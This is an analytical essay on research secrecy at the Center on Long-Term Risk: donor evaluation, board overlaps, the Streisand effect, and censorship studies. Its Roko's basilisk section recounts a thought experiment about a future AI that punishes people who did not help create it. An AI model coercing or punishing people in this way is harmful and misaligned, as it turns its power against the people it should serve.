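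Besides catching mistakes, private workshops can inspire outsiders to produce public research. Adrian Hutter, a researcher at Google in Zurich, wrote a paper on how players learn when they can see each other's strategies, and CLR reported that conversations at one of its 2019 workshops had inspired it. But CLR could invite only researchers it already knew of, such as Hutter.

Private comments can also be better than public ones, as CLR found with its 2022 series on AI conflict. An expert who has agreed to read a draft will usually spend more time on it than someone who finds it on a forum, and may be franker in private.

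Donors, however, hear about these comments only from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In 2022 CLR also asked individual alignment researchers for advice. It reported that their advice had either encouraged it to continue its existing work or led it to give more attention to areas it now focuses on. CLR therefore agreed with all the advice in this account. The account may be accurate, but if an adviser had called a whole line of research mistaken and CLR had disagreed, donors would not know. On a public forum, they could have read both the objection and CLR's reply.

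Even a reader who is free to speak would find it hard to publish an objection. To explain what is wrong with an unpublished argument, the reader has to describe it, which may reveal what CLR wanted to withhold. If the reader says only that the argument is bad, the public cannot check that claim. A private reader can therefore help CLR improve a draft but cannot easily warn anyone else about it.

### Peer review and track record

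Conference referees are more independent because CLR does not choose them. In 2022 a major AI conference accepted a paper by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton on games in which players can reveal private information and make commitments that depend on what others reveal. Referees can judge whether such a paper's results follow from its assumptions. They do not normally ask whether these games resemble the conflicts most likely to cause astronomical suffering, or whether a charity should spend its money studying them. CLR's more strategic research addresses such questions, and much of it is unpublished.

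In its review of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described both published and unpublished work. Tristan Cook, then a CLR researcher, had published a model of how likely a civilization from Earth is to meet aliens. S. Jay Olson, who studies extraterrestrial civilizations, cited it and called it "fascinating and complete", and the economist Robin Hanson encouraged Cook to publish it academically. For the ideas that Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo had not written up, CLR could report only fruitful conversations with people at organizations such as Open Philanthropy and MIRI. These ideas may have been better than Cook's model, but donors had much less evidence about them.

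Judging a group by its track record avoids some of these difficulties. The same people write the public and the private work, and someone who reasons carefully in one will probably do so in the other. Larks believed that donors who look for brilliant individuals tend to overfund skilled talkers and their own friends, and so put a lot of weight on past results, though Larks meant results that outsiders could see.

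A group's published papers are likely to be more finished and less sensitive than the rest of its writing, and CLR's often contain a proof or an experiment that a referee can check. Private memos about strategy depend more on guesses about the distant future, and a researcher who is very good at proofs can still be poor at such guesses. CLR's published papers are therefore good evidence that its staff are competent, but weaker evidence that their unpublished conclusions are right.

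Private work that later becomes public is a better guide to the quality of unpublished research. The idea of surrogate goals, once unpublished, has held up well enough under outside scrutiny to become part of a research program. But groups are more likely to publish ideas that worked, so a few successes are weak evidence of the average quality of private work. CLR could give donors a fairer sample by listing all its internal documents from some past year and reporting what became of each, including those it now thinks were mistaken. Few of the titles would be dangerous to publish.

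Participants in Eevee's discussion disagreed about whether anyone can do better than this. CEvans argued that longtermist work has no concrete feedback, so an evaluator can only look at people's records and the quality of their reasoning, which is roughly what grantmakers already ask donors to trust. Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, replied that most projects have intermediate steps that can be tested. For example, his team can check whether its methods find known viruses in genetic data. CEvans accepted this but thought that linking such tests to a lower risk of catastrophe still depended on a chain of guesses.

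S-risk research has fewer steps that outsiders can check than pandemic detection does, because nobody can observe an s-risk that did not happen. Outsiders could still check a theorem, rerun an experiment on a language model, or see whether an earlier forecast about AI came true. These checks would not show that the Center on Long-Term Risk had reduced the risk of astronomical suffering, but they would show whether its research was careful, which donors cannot tell from work they never see.

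### A donor comparing two groups

Suppose two groups each spend $1.2 million a year and report writing 12 papers. Group A publishes all 12, while Group B publishes four and says the other eight are too dangerous to release. A donor reads the 16 public papers and finds them equally good, so she counts each as one unit of value.

On one side of Larks's dilemma, an outsider counts only the papers she can read. Group A then scores 12 and Group B scores 4, and Group A's papers cost $100,000 each while Group B's seem to cost $300,000. Group B could triple its score by publishing its other eight papers, however dangerous they are. On the other side, she believes Group B's claim to have written those eight papers, and both groups score 12. But a group that had written only four papers and invented the other eight would also score 12.

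She could also estimate what the hidden papers are worth. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that all eight are sound or that only two are, which averages to five sound papers, and that a sound private paper does half as much good as a public one because fewer people can correct it or build on it. Group B's score is then 4 + (5 × 0.5), or 6.5. To match Group A's score of 12, each sound hidden paper would have to be 3.2 times as valuable as a public one before she halves its value for being private. That is possible, since a paper may be secret because its subject is so serious, but she can't check this without seeing the papers and would have to rely on Group B's claim.

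Suppose Group B lets an independent expert read two of the eight papers. If only two are sound and the expert picks at random, the chance of picking exactly those two is 2/8 × 1/7, or 1 in 28. So if both randomly picked papers are sound, the donor's probability that all eight are sound rises from 50% to about 97%. If Group B picks the papers, it can show the expert two sound ones whether two or all eight are sound, so the donor's probability stays at 50%.

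| How the donor judges Group B | Group B's score (Group A scores 12) |
|---|---|
| Counts only published papers | 4 |
| Believes Group B's account | 12 |
| Estimates the value of the hidden papers | 6.5 |
| Makes the same estimate after Group B picks two sound papers to show an expert | 6.5 |
| Makes the same estimate after an expert picks two at random and finds both sound | 7.9 |

For the random check to work, Group B has to give the expert a complete list of its unpublished papers. Otherwise it could leave out the bad ones. The expert also has to be free to tell donors that a paper was poor, without revealing its contents. CLR asks chosen colleagues to comment on chosen drafts, which is closer to letting Group B pick the papers. In 2020, CLR considered in-depth assessments by outside experts, which could have been closer to the random check, depending on who selected the work.

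Even if the donor were certain that all eight hidden papers were sound, Group B would score only 8, because other researchers still could not use them. Each hidden paper would have to be twice as valuable as a public one for Group B to match Group A. A donor who thinks preventing the worst outcomes is far more important than anything in Group A's papers might reasonably accept that the hidden papers are that valuable and support Group B.

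## Who gets to decide what is published

A donor who cannot read a group's unpublished papers has to rely on someone who has. Critics of secrecy object that a few researchers see the evidence and decide what everyone else may see, and outsiders then defer to them because they have seen it. This gives the researchers epistemic authority, meaning that other people treat their word as a reason to believe something without checking it. Everyone relies on such authority, for instance when taking a doctor's advice, but a patient can get a second opinion from a doctor the first one did not choose. Readers of s-risk research often have no way to get a similarly independent opinion.

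### How private knowledge becomes authority

Suppose a small group concludes in an unpublished paper that one kind of AI conflict is the most likely source of s-risks, and decides that the paper is too hazardous to release. An outsider who thinks other causes matter more can argue only against the public version of the case, and the group can honestly reply that its best reasons are in the paper. Onlookers tend to trust the group because they see that it has more information. That trust makes them more willing to accept the group's judgment that its next paper is also too hazardous to release, so the information gap grows.

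The choice of readers can strengthen the effect. Suppose half of all competent researchers accept the group's main premises and therefore agree with its drafts, while the other half reject both. The group sends its first draft to ten researchers picked at random, and on average five agree with it. It sends the second draft to those five and to five new readers picked at random, so on average 7.5 of the ten agree. If it again replaces only the readers who disagreed, an average of 8.75 agree with the third draft. The group can truthfully report that almost nine in ten outside readers support its conclusions, although opinion in the wider field has not changed. This can happen even if the group never excludes critics on purpose, because people who reject its premises may stop offering comments.

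Some evidence suggests that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) selects for agreement. In a survey, it asked participants in its 2021 seminars whether they would recommend the seminars to a "value-aligned friend or colleague". On the web page of the *CLR Fund*, which makes grants for work on s-risks, staff justified several small career grants that year partly by the recipient's commitment to CLR's mission. Three of the 2021 summer fellows went on to permanent jobs at CLR. A charity has good reason to invest in people who share its aims, and none of this shows whom CLR asks to review drafts. But the people it trains and funds are the most likely to understand its unpublished work, and therefore to vouch for it.

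### Overlapping boards and a shared funder

The best public record of who held which position is from 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) then had five board seats, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. Several people with CLR connections also ran the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss grantmaking nonprofit that named its four board members on its *Transparency* page that year.

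| Person | Position at CLR | Position elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly | Chair of the board in 2021 | President of CERR |
| David Althaus | Board member until December 2021 | Vice president of CERR |
| Jonas Vollmer | Director until June 2020; board member from December 2021 | Board member of CERR |
| Daniel Kestenholz | Part-time operations analyst until 2020 | Board member of CERR |
| Tobias Baumann | Board member in 2021 | Center for Reducing Suffering |

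Max Daniel and Chi Nguyen held the other two CLR seats. CERR board members therefore held two of CLR's five seats at any one time, short of a majority. Half of CERR's board also sat on CLR's board at any one time, and every CERR board member had worked for CLR or helped govern it. The overlap shrank when CLR became an independent UK charity. Donnelly does not appear among the trustees CLR named for the new charity, which left Vollmer as the only known link between the boards.

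By the end of 2020, CLR staff were also advising CERR on grants, and CERR had committed to paying roughly what CLR called its "fair share" of CLR's costs. In its review of 2021, CLR reported about $1.24 million in grants from CERR, two-thirds of what CLR had planned to spend that year, though some of the money may have been for later years. Staff wrote that they might have serious difficulty keeping up their work without CERR's continued support.

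Like CERR, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was a large funder of CLR. In early December 2021 CLR had net assets of about 2.07 million Swiss francs, but this included about 1.2 million that the Fund had promised and not yet paid, and another 270,000 promised by CERR. Without those promises CLR had 602,000 francs, enough for about two and a half months at its planned rate of spending.

CLR's advice also influenced where much larger sums went. Partly on its recommendation, CERR invested in the AI company Anthropic, committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, and gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for a laboratory led by Vincent Conitzer. The last two commitments came to about ten times CLR's 2021 budget. Three CLR staff members helped set up the new foundation. CLR staff were satisfied with the size and rigor of their recommendations but thought they had failed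 to study possible grant areas systematically. They had usually looked into opportunities they heard about through their network.

A funder acted on the advice of a group whose research was largely unpublished, and the group found many of the candidates among people it already knew. This is the best evidence for the charge about authority. But CLR had made part of the case for this work in its public research agenda on AI conflict, so outsiders could dispute the general direction even if they could not see all the reasoning.

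The grants also affect who can independently check CLR's research. Conitzer's laboratory has some of the people best qualified to find a mistake in an unpublished paper on bargaining, but it was started partly because of CLR's recommendation. An established professor can still tell CLR that a proof is wrong, but a donor who wants a wholly independent opinion would do better to ask someone else.

These records contain no case of a board member or funder deciding what CLR published. The Center for Reducing Suffering sought the publicity that CLR avoided, although Baumann had a position at both, which suggests that a shared board member does not impose the same policy on both organizations.

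### From CERR to Macroscopic Ventures

CERR changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* wiki entry. It is almost certainly the same foundation as Macroscopic Ventures. The wiki's editors have since retitled the entry *Macroscopic Ventures*, and both organizations date from 2019 and give Basel as their location. CERR was registered there, and Macroscopic Ventures describes itself as a Swiss nonprofit based there in its profile on the nonprofit job site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*. The April 2026 version of the wiki entry lists CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation among past grantees and Anthropic among past investments.

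According to successive wiki edits on the EA Forum, Macroscopic's equity was around $45 million in late 2020, $550 million in September 2021, mostly in assets it could not easily sell, and $200 million in July 2022. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025 and now says it can put up to $100 million a year into grants and investments. In October 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk still listed Macroscopic among its institutional donors, along with Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

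The foundation's priorities overlap with CLR's. They include conflict involving AI and the misuse of AI by malevolent people, a subject Althaus and Baumann introduced in their 2020 forum post. CLR's influence may explain the overlap, but Althaus was also vice president of the foundation and could have brought the idea himself. CLR no longer names its trustees on its website, so donors cannot tell from the site whether any of them also serve Macroscopic.

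### Conflict-of-interest rules

CLR has published one specific rule, which bars the fund it runs from making grants to CLR or its affiliated projects "because of the conflict of interest". Three managers decide on the fund's grants by simple majority. Baumann, Emery Cooper and Stefan Torges, the managers responsible for every grant from 2023 to March 2026, have all held positions at CLR.

The rule prevents CLR from paying itself out of money that donors gave for others, but it does not cover people close to CLR. In 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk fund gave two researchers about £3,200 and $3,000 for projects with CLR staff before they joined CLR as fellows. Paying for a short joint project is a sensible way to try out a future colleague, but it keeps funding decisions within the same circle of people. They do not always agree, and when the fund gave $251,060 to the University of Michigan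 for research on bargaining agents, it disclosed that its managers had disagreed about how useful the research would be.

CLR has not posted a general policy for trustees who also serve one of its funders. Trustees of English charities have a legal duty to manage conflicts of interest, so CLR may have an internal one. Whether Donnelly and the others stepped aside when CERR decided on grants to CLR matters more than their holding both roles, but CLR did not report this.

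Conflict-of-interest rules are possible even where everyone knows everyone. The Long-Term Future Fund drafted a policy that sorted conflicts by how serious they were. Members had to tell each other about some conflicts, disclose others publicly when recommending a grant, and withdraw from the vote or drop the grant in the worst cases. Because the drafters expected to have dealt with many applicants before, they let relatively few conflicts block a grant.

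### Critics inside effective altruism

Two wider critiques concern the movement that most s-risk researchers come from. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both study existential risk, published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that their field lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach. In a forum post announcing the paper, Cremer said writing it was the most emotionally draining work they had done. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed the paper. About half of the reviewers were scholars the two had sought out because they expected them to be skeptical.

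According to Cremer, many reviewers from the effective altruism movement argued fairly with her and her co-author and improved the paper. Others, she said, accused the two of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending major funders. Senior scholars told the two privately that criticizing central figures could cost people their funding. Cremer wrote that she did not know whether this fear was justified. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry about the pressure and wanted to fund such critical work.

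She was describing existential-risk research in general and did not accuse CLR or the Center for Reducing Suffering of anything. The reviewers she described were worried about money, whereas CLR's stated reason for withholding research is the danger of drawing attention to s-risks. Her experience is still relevant to any group that relies on private readers, because such readers can press writers not to publish for reasons unrelated to safety. If an organization rejects a draft as hazardous, outsiders who never see the draft cannot tell whether safety was the reason. Cremer also asked the movement to "stop classifying everything as info hazards", though she gave no examples in the post. She and Kemp published despite the pressure.

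In January 2023 about ten members of the movement, anonymous for fear of losing work and funding, posted *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. They had written most of it before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. They argued that a few people with close social ties controlled most of the funding and sat on many of the boards, and that people used "value-aligned" to mean loyal to a set of orthodox opinions. They also argued that the movement welcomed technical corrections but resisted criticism of its basic assumptions or leading figures, so researchers who depended on its money learned to keep quiet.

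They also cited four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino set for objectivity in a scientific community: recognized ways to criticize, shared standards, a community that responds to criticism, and equal intellectual authority. They thought effective altruism did better on the first two than on the last two. Withholding research makes the first condition harder to meet, because outsiders can't criticize a paper they haven't seen. It also makes authority less equal by giving more of it to people who have seen the paper.

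The contributors drew most of their examples from existential-risk research, but some of the patterns they described are clearer in the s-risk field. They objected that about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's staff had once worked at a single institute in Oxford, whereas all four of CERR's board members had a past or present position at CLR. But the contributors offered little direct evidence that funders had punished critics, and because they were anonymous, readers could not check the experiences they reported. One commenter objected that some of their reforms would undermine each other, because an organization that hired outside experts who did not share its aims and then let the staff run it democratically would soon have different aims. An s-risk group that adopted both reforms might decide to work on other problems.

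### Size, expertise and the freedom to publish

The field's small size is a good explanation for the overlaps. If fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on s-risks in 2022, two organizations looking for board members who understood the subject would naturally choose some of the same ones. A board of outsiders might also govern badly. But the small size also makes disclosure more important, because donors can't rely on separate boards to protect them. CLR could publish a list of its trustees' other positions without revealing anything about its research.

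Defenders of secrecy can also say that specialists judge hazards better than the public does, but specialist knowledge helps with only part of that judgment. Someone who knows the literature can tell whether a draft contains a new method for making threats or repeats an old idea. A game theorist has no special knowledge of whether a journalist would sensationalize the draft or an extremist would act on it. People who study extremism might judge that better. Researchers may also overestimate how dangerous their own findings are, since a dangerous finding sounds important.

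CLR cannot stop anyone from publishing elsewhere. Simon Knutsson, for example, published his complaints about private coordination between a funder and its grantee. Even people close to CLR have published objections to ideas that it or its allies favored. Vojta Kovařík posted *Formalizing Objections Against Surrogate Goals* in 2021 after doing most of the work during a trial with CLR, which listed the post among its outputs for the year. The same list includes an article by Anthony DiGiovanni, then a grantee and later a CLR staff member, disputing the claim that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. These cases suggest that CLR does not demand agreement from everyone it pays.

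The freedom to publish is less useful for challenging a withheld paper, because even the people who read it privately can hardly criticize it in public. Outsiders therefore have to rely on those readers to correct each other.

### When the peers think alike

Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to peers as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. A majority of five reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time will be wrong 0.9% of the time, but only if they make their mistakes independently. Reviewers who share a funder or a set of assumptions will sometimes all make the same mistake.

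Let c be the probability that the five reviewers in effect make one shared judgment, which is wrong 10% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. The chance that the majority is wrong is then

c × 10% + (1 − c) × 0.9%

| Chance of a single shared judgment (c) | Chance that a majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 10% |

Deference still helps in the middle rows, since each reviewer alone would be wrong 10% of the time. But adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. If c is 50%, the error rate cannot fall below 5% however many people vote. Three fully independent reviewers would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, so they would do better than fifty like-minded colleagues.

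Adding one outsider to the panel helps only if the other reviewers have to answer the outsider's objection before they decide. If the panel only counts votes, four reviewers who share a mistake will outvote the outsider.

Nobody has measured c for s-risk research, and it surely varies with the question. Colleagues who share every moral belief can still catch different errors in a proof. They are much more likely to agree, rightly or wrongly, that raising the salience of s-risks is dangerous, because they got that belief from the same few papers and conversations. Private review is therefore weakest at judging this danger, which CLR has given as its reason for withholding research.

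Anonymity may help if reviewers agree because they are afraid to contradict a funder or a senior colleague, but not if they all sincerely hold the same assumption. *Doing EA Better* recommended the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds without knowing who wrote what. If this halved c from 50% to 25%, the error rate in the example would fall from 5.4% to 3.1%.

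Organizations with the same funder do not always share assumptions. Open Philanthropy has funded both CLR and organizations that focus mainly on preventing extinction, and staff at the two kinds of organization disagree about how much weight suffering deserves. The Center for Reducing Suffering shares much of CLR's moral outlook but relies on individual donors. A researcher at DeepMind or a game theorist on an ordinary university salary may share neither the outlook nor the funders. Such readers need some patience with an unusual subject, but they do not have to accept its ethics. Larks rejected those ethics and still raised a substantive objection to the work on safe Pareto improvements.

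## Whether secrecy draws more attention

Critics of secrecy also argue that it defeats its own purpose, because people become curious about whatever someone tries to hide. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to have an aerial photograph of her Malibu house removed from an environmental activist's website. As *Censorship is Futile* (2014) recounts, she lost the $50 million lawsuit, and the news coverage brought more than a million visitors to the site. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a note from 1877, gives a much earlier example. It repeats a report that a book in England had sold 500 copies before an attempt to suppress it and 125,000 since.

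This criticism matters especially for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), because if withholding a paper drew more attention to s-risks than publishing it would, CLR would be causing the harm it wants to prevent.

### Silence, announcement and removal

Streisand tried to remove something the public could already see. But when a research group never releases a draft, outsiders cannot be curious about it because they have never heard of it, so the main danger is a leak.

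A group can also announce that it is withholding work, as CLR did in its footnote. How much curiosity this arouses probably depends on how specific the announcement is. CLR's footnote gave readers no title or topic to search for. If a group instead said it had found a particular method of making threats and would never describe it, readers would have something specific to try to work out.

Taking down published research is the form of secrecy most likely to draw attention, because some people have already read the text and may have kept copies, and its author may complain in public. CLR's annual reviews describe drafts it never released but do not mention any research it published and then took down.

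Psychologists use the term reactance for wanting something more because someone has restricted it. In experiments in the 1970s, Stephen Worchel and colleagues found that people wanted to hear a speech more once they learned it had been censored. The participants had to know about the censorship, so these results apply when an organization removes a publication or announces that it is withholding one, but not when it withholds one without saying so.

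### The deleted post on LessWrong

The best-known removal in this area took place on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it, so merely reading the argument could put someone at risk. The forum's founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided to suppress the post. This was not a suffering-risk organization's decision, and CLR's predecessor did not yet exist.

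Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in an angry comment, then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the subject. The ban lasted several years and had the opposite of its intended effect, according to *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. RationalWiki's separate article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, says that people first called the post "the Forbidden Post". The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011 and began trending on Google only in late 2012. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the idea and *Slate* ran an article about it.

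The ban is still part of the story's appeal. IFLScience, a popular science site, calls the idea a "banned thought experiment" in the headline of *Roko's Basilisk*. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critic of Yudkowsky's 2025 book mentioned the ban and told readers that the deleted discussion is still available on the Internet Archive.

The ban also left outsiders badly informed. Most LessWrong users who commented had rejected Roko's argument, but the ban gave them little chance to say so, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. Outsiders inferred from the deletion that the site's members believed the argument. Many also misunderstood its purpose, because later accounts presented it as a way to frighten people into donating, when Roko was arguing against building the kind of AI it described. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's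 basilisk*, a LessWrong post published after the ban ended, puts much of the blame on the site's moderation.

Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had been shocked to see Roko immediately post an idea in public that Roko himself believed would harm its readers. Yudkowsky thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but feared that some variant of it might work. He saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it, so he thought it should come down however small the danger was. He admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish and said he had not expected the affair to grow as it did.

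This is the break-even rule for publication with the benefit set at zero. Yudkowsky mistakenly left out the chance that the deletion would spread the idea.

The Roko's basilisk affair is weaker evidence for the Streisand effect than its fame suggests. Yudkowsky insulted the author, deleted the post and banned the subject all at once, so nobody can tell how much each action contributed to the attention that followed. The idea also has the appeal of a horror story, since it seems to threaten whoever reads it. The name began trending only two years later, which suggests that later retellings mattered more than curiosity at the time of the deletion. The Alignment Forum entry warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single, unusual incident.

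### Internet censorship in China

Researchers have much better data on government censorship. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) cites work by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts on China's sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts collected about 419,000 Instagram posts from that September and October tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people in the sample who posted each day fell by 47%, from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it.

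The block therefore reduced Instagram use and did not produce a Streisand effect, which would have attracted new people to it. But the people who stayed needed software to bypass the government's controls, and this also gave them access to every other blocked site. One such app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in a day. The rate at which people in China opened Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%, and views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also increased sharply.

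Hobbs and Roberts called this a gateway effect. Most of the new Twitter users began by following entertainers and athletes, and some then came across political news. Hobbs and Roberts expected such effects mainly where a block is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and the government is unlikely to punish them for evading the block.

Chen and Yang randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to keep their censored internet or to receive free tools for bypassing the censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of the students who received the tools never used them. Of those who did, almost none spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

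Some of the students also received incentives to visit Western news sites for four months. After the incentives ended, they still spent more time on foreign news, an average increase of 435%, and about 23% of these newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. The students had underestimated how valuable the information was until someone encouraged them to look. Yang told the American Economic Association that debates about censorship had focused on the supply of information and neglected the demand for it.

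The experiment counts against the idea that people generally seek out whatever is forbidden. It is less reassuring for s-risk research, where the concern is a few unusually motivated readers. A sadistic or vengeful person might look for something that almost every student in Beijing would ignore.

### Banned books and a harassment forum

Two research groups have reported apparently conflicting results on book bans in American schools and libraries. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) compared library loans of the 25 most frequently banned titles with loans of similar unbanned books. After the bans, loans of the banned titles rose by 12% relative to the others, and by 11.2% in states without any bans. The whole increase came from books by lesser-known authors, and titles that got a lot of attention on Twitter gained more. Records from Seattle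 suggest that children accounted for part of the rise. That fits reactance, the tendency to want something more because it is restricted, but news about the bans may also have told children that the books existed.

Spoon, Langrock and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that book bans increased or suppressed nationwide interest in individual books. One of the researchers later reported in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* that the bans had little effect on Google searches.

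Both results can be right. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues chose prominent cases, each banned more than five times. Spoon and colleagues point out that banned books are often unpopular titles by little-known authors, and a ban can't prompt people to look for a book if they never hear about it. Even in the prominent cases, the effect was far smaller than in the famous stories. A 12% rise is noticeable, but sales of the English book in the 1877 note supposedly rose 250-fold.

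Removing material can also attract attention at first and still reduce its audience in the end. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, studied Kiwi Farms, an online forum notorious for harassment. In late 2022, several technology companies stopped serving the forum after a public campaign. The campaign briefly raised public awareness of the forum and brought in many newcomers, and the site was back within months. Even so, posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members remained. This pattern is a problem for a group that worries about dangerous readers, because the most determined readers are the least likely to give up.

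Platforms can also make something less visible without removing it. After YouTube announced changes to its recommendations, people shared far fewer conspiracy videos on other sites, according to *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020). The paper warns that deleting popular videos could instead provoke accusations of censorship and rally a channel's followers, but this is a prediction rather than a finding. A research group can similarly publish a sensitive result in a technical paper and not promote it. One LessWrong commenter observed that experts often protect dangerous knowledge by putting it on page 425 of the third volume of a textbook. Much of CLR's published work on threats is also hard for casual readers to follow.

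### How far this applies to unpublished drafts

Findings about state censorship apply only loosely to a small charity. China blocked a service that millions of people used every day, and many of them made an effort to regain access. Withholding a paper that was never released interrupts no one's habits, so it cannot produce a gateway effect. A charity that declines to publish its own work also leaves others free to write about the subject, which should provoke less anger than a government ban.

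In other ways, secrecy may be more likely to draw attention to s-risk research. The Beijing students had little interest in foreign politics, but people who work on AI risk already care about the subject, and many of them know each other. A rumor about an alarming unpublished result could reach most of them within days. They would have no copy of the paper to check it against, so the rumor might also be worse than the actual result.

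Whether secrecy increases the expected number of readers depends on the chance of a leak and on how much more attention a leaked paper gets than a published one. Suppose 300 people would read a paper if an organization published it, almost nobody would read it if it stayed private, and 3,000 would read it if it leaked. The leaked paper would get more readers because the secrecy would make it news. Withholding the paper would then lead to more readers on average only if the chance of a leak were above 300 divided by 3,000, or 10%.

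If the group sends the draft to ten people and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, just below the break-even point. With twenty people it is about 18%, and the expected number of readers is about 550, well above the 300 from open publication. But if a leaked paper would attract no more readers than a published one, secrecy would not increase the expected audience, however many people had the draft.

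These numbers are invented, and the number of readers is only a rough guide to danger. Still, they suggest that secrecy is unlikely to backfire when a draft stays among a few colleagues. The risk is greater when a draft circulates widely under a request for confidentiality, especially if outsiders would find the secrecy itself scandalous.

### The leaked guidelines

The 2019 communication guidelines from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and Nick Beckstead were in roughly that position until Simon Knutsson quoted them publicly that October.

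The visible reaction was small, consisting mainly of the essay on Knutsson's own website, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, and some comments under EAF's plans in December. Knutsson reported that some people he heard from found his points weak, while one philosopher thought the private coordination sounded corrupt. The controversy seems to have stayed mostly within effective altruism and academic philosophy, and it drew no coverage like the *Slate* article about the basilisk.

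The guidelines probably still drew more notice than they would have if EAF had posted them in March 2019. Advice on how to write about the long-term future is not exciting, and much of Knutsson's complaint was that the arrangement was private. Publishing the guidelines would have removed that part of his complaint, though his other objections might well have started an argument anyway.

Comment counts cannot settle whether secrecy draws more attention. Readers already knew about the dispute when EAF released the documents, so their interest in December was partly a result of the leak. A fair comparison would need similar guidelines that a similar organization had published from the start.

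There is better evidence that the secrecy affected what people believed. For example, the reader who thought the arrangement was a one-sided compromise did not know about Beckstead's document. An EAF staff member replied that an earlier post had mentioned it only in passing and that readers had apparently got an incomplete impression. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the basilisk, where critics' accounts reached the public years before a full explanation did.

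However, the attention went to the conduct of EAF and its funder. The leak may have damaged their reputations, but it gave nobody a new way to cause suffering. Knutsson feared a different side effect, that people would become better at hiding problematic behavior.

### Why famous failures prove little

Defenders of secrecy can reasonably argue that the well-known examples of secrecy backfiring are unrepresentative, because people usually don't hear about secrecy that succeeds. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* suggested that censorship might work 99% of the time, with the public hearing only about the other 1%.

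The same commenter gave examples from Reddit, where moderators can remove a comment without telling its author, who still sees it in place. On Reddit's technology forum, an automated program reportedly deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. One user posted for three years without realizing that nobody else could see the posts. Another commenter objected that most active users would notice much sooner and that such extreme cases are weak evidence about typical ones. Somebody also eventually discovered the removals in both examples, so the secrecy did not fully succeed in either.

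The known cases can be misleading. Suppose groups withhold 1,000 papers, every failure becomes public, and outsiders learn of only one success in a thousand. The known cases would then make withholding seem to fail more often than it does.

| Papers for which secrecy backfires | Known failures | Known successes, on average | Failures as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 91% |
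| 10% | 100 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5 | 99.9% |

In every row, nearly all the known cases are failures, even when secrecy works 99% of the time. The number of known failures would be more informative, because it rises from 10 to 500. But to calculate a failure rate from that number, an outsider would need to know how many papers the groups have withheld, and CLR has never given a figure.

However, defenders of secrecy cannot count every unnoticed draft as a success. Many would probably have attracted as little interest as CLR's published series on AI conflict. Keeping such a draft private barely reduces the attention it gets, but the group still misses any criticism it might have received.

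The more systematic studies, which do not start from famous failures, mostly found modest effects. Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen students access to the uncensored internet, and Spoon and colleagues looked beyond the most famous banned books. Their results cast doubt on whether suppression usually backfires, but neither study examined confidential research in a small professional community. CLR could improve on this evidence by publishing how many drafts it has deliberately withheld and how many of those have leaked, without describing any of them.

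## How other research bodies review hazardous work

An organization can count the drafts it has withheld only if it records each decision to withhold one. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has not publicly described a procedure for making or recording these decisions. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about research that could help someone cause an epidemic, and some of the bodies that oversee or advise them have written down their procedures.

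### RAND's questionnaire

One of the most detailed procedures comes from the Meselson Center, the part of the research organization RAND that studies biological threats. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) set out 26 questions about the information a project may produce. They do not cover the physical dangers of laboratory work.

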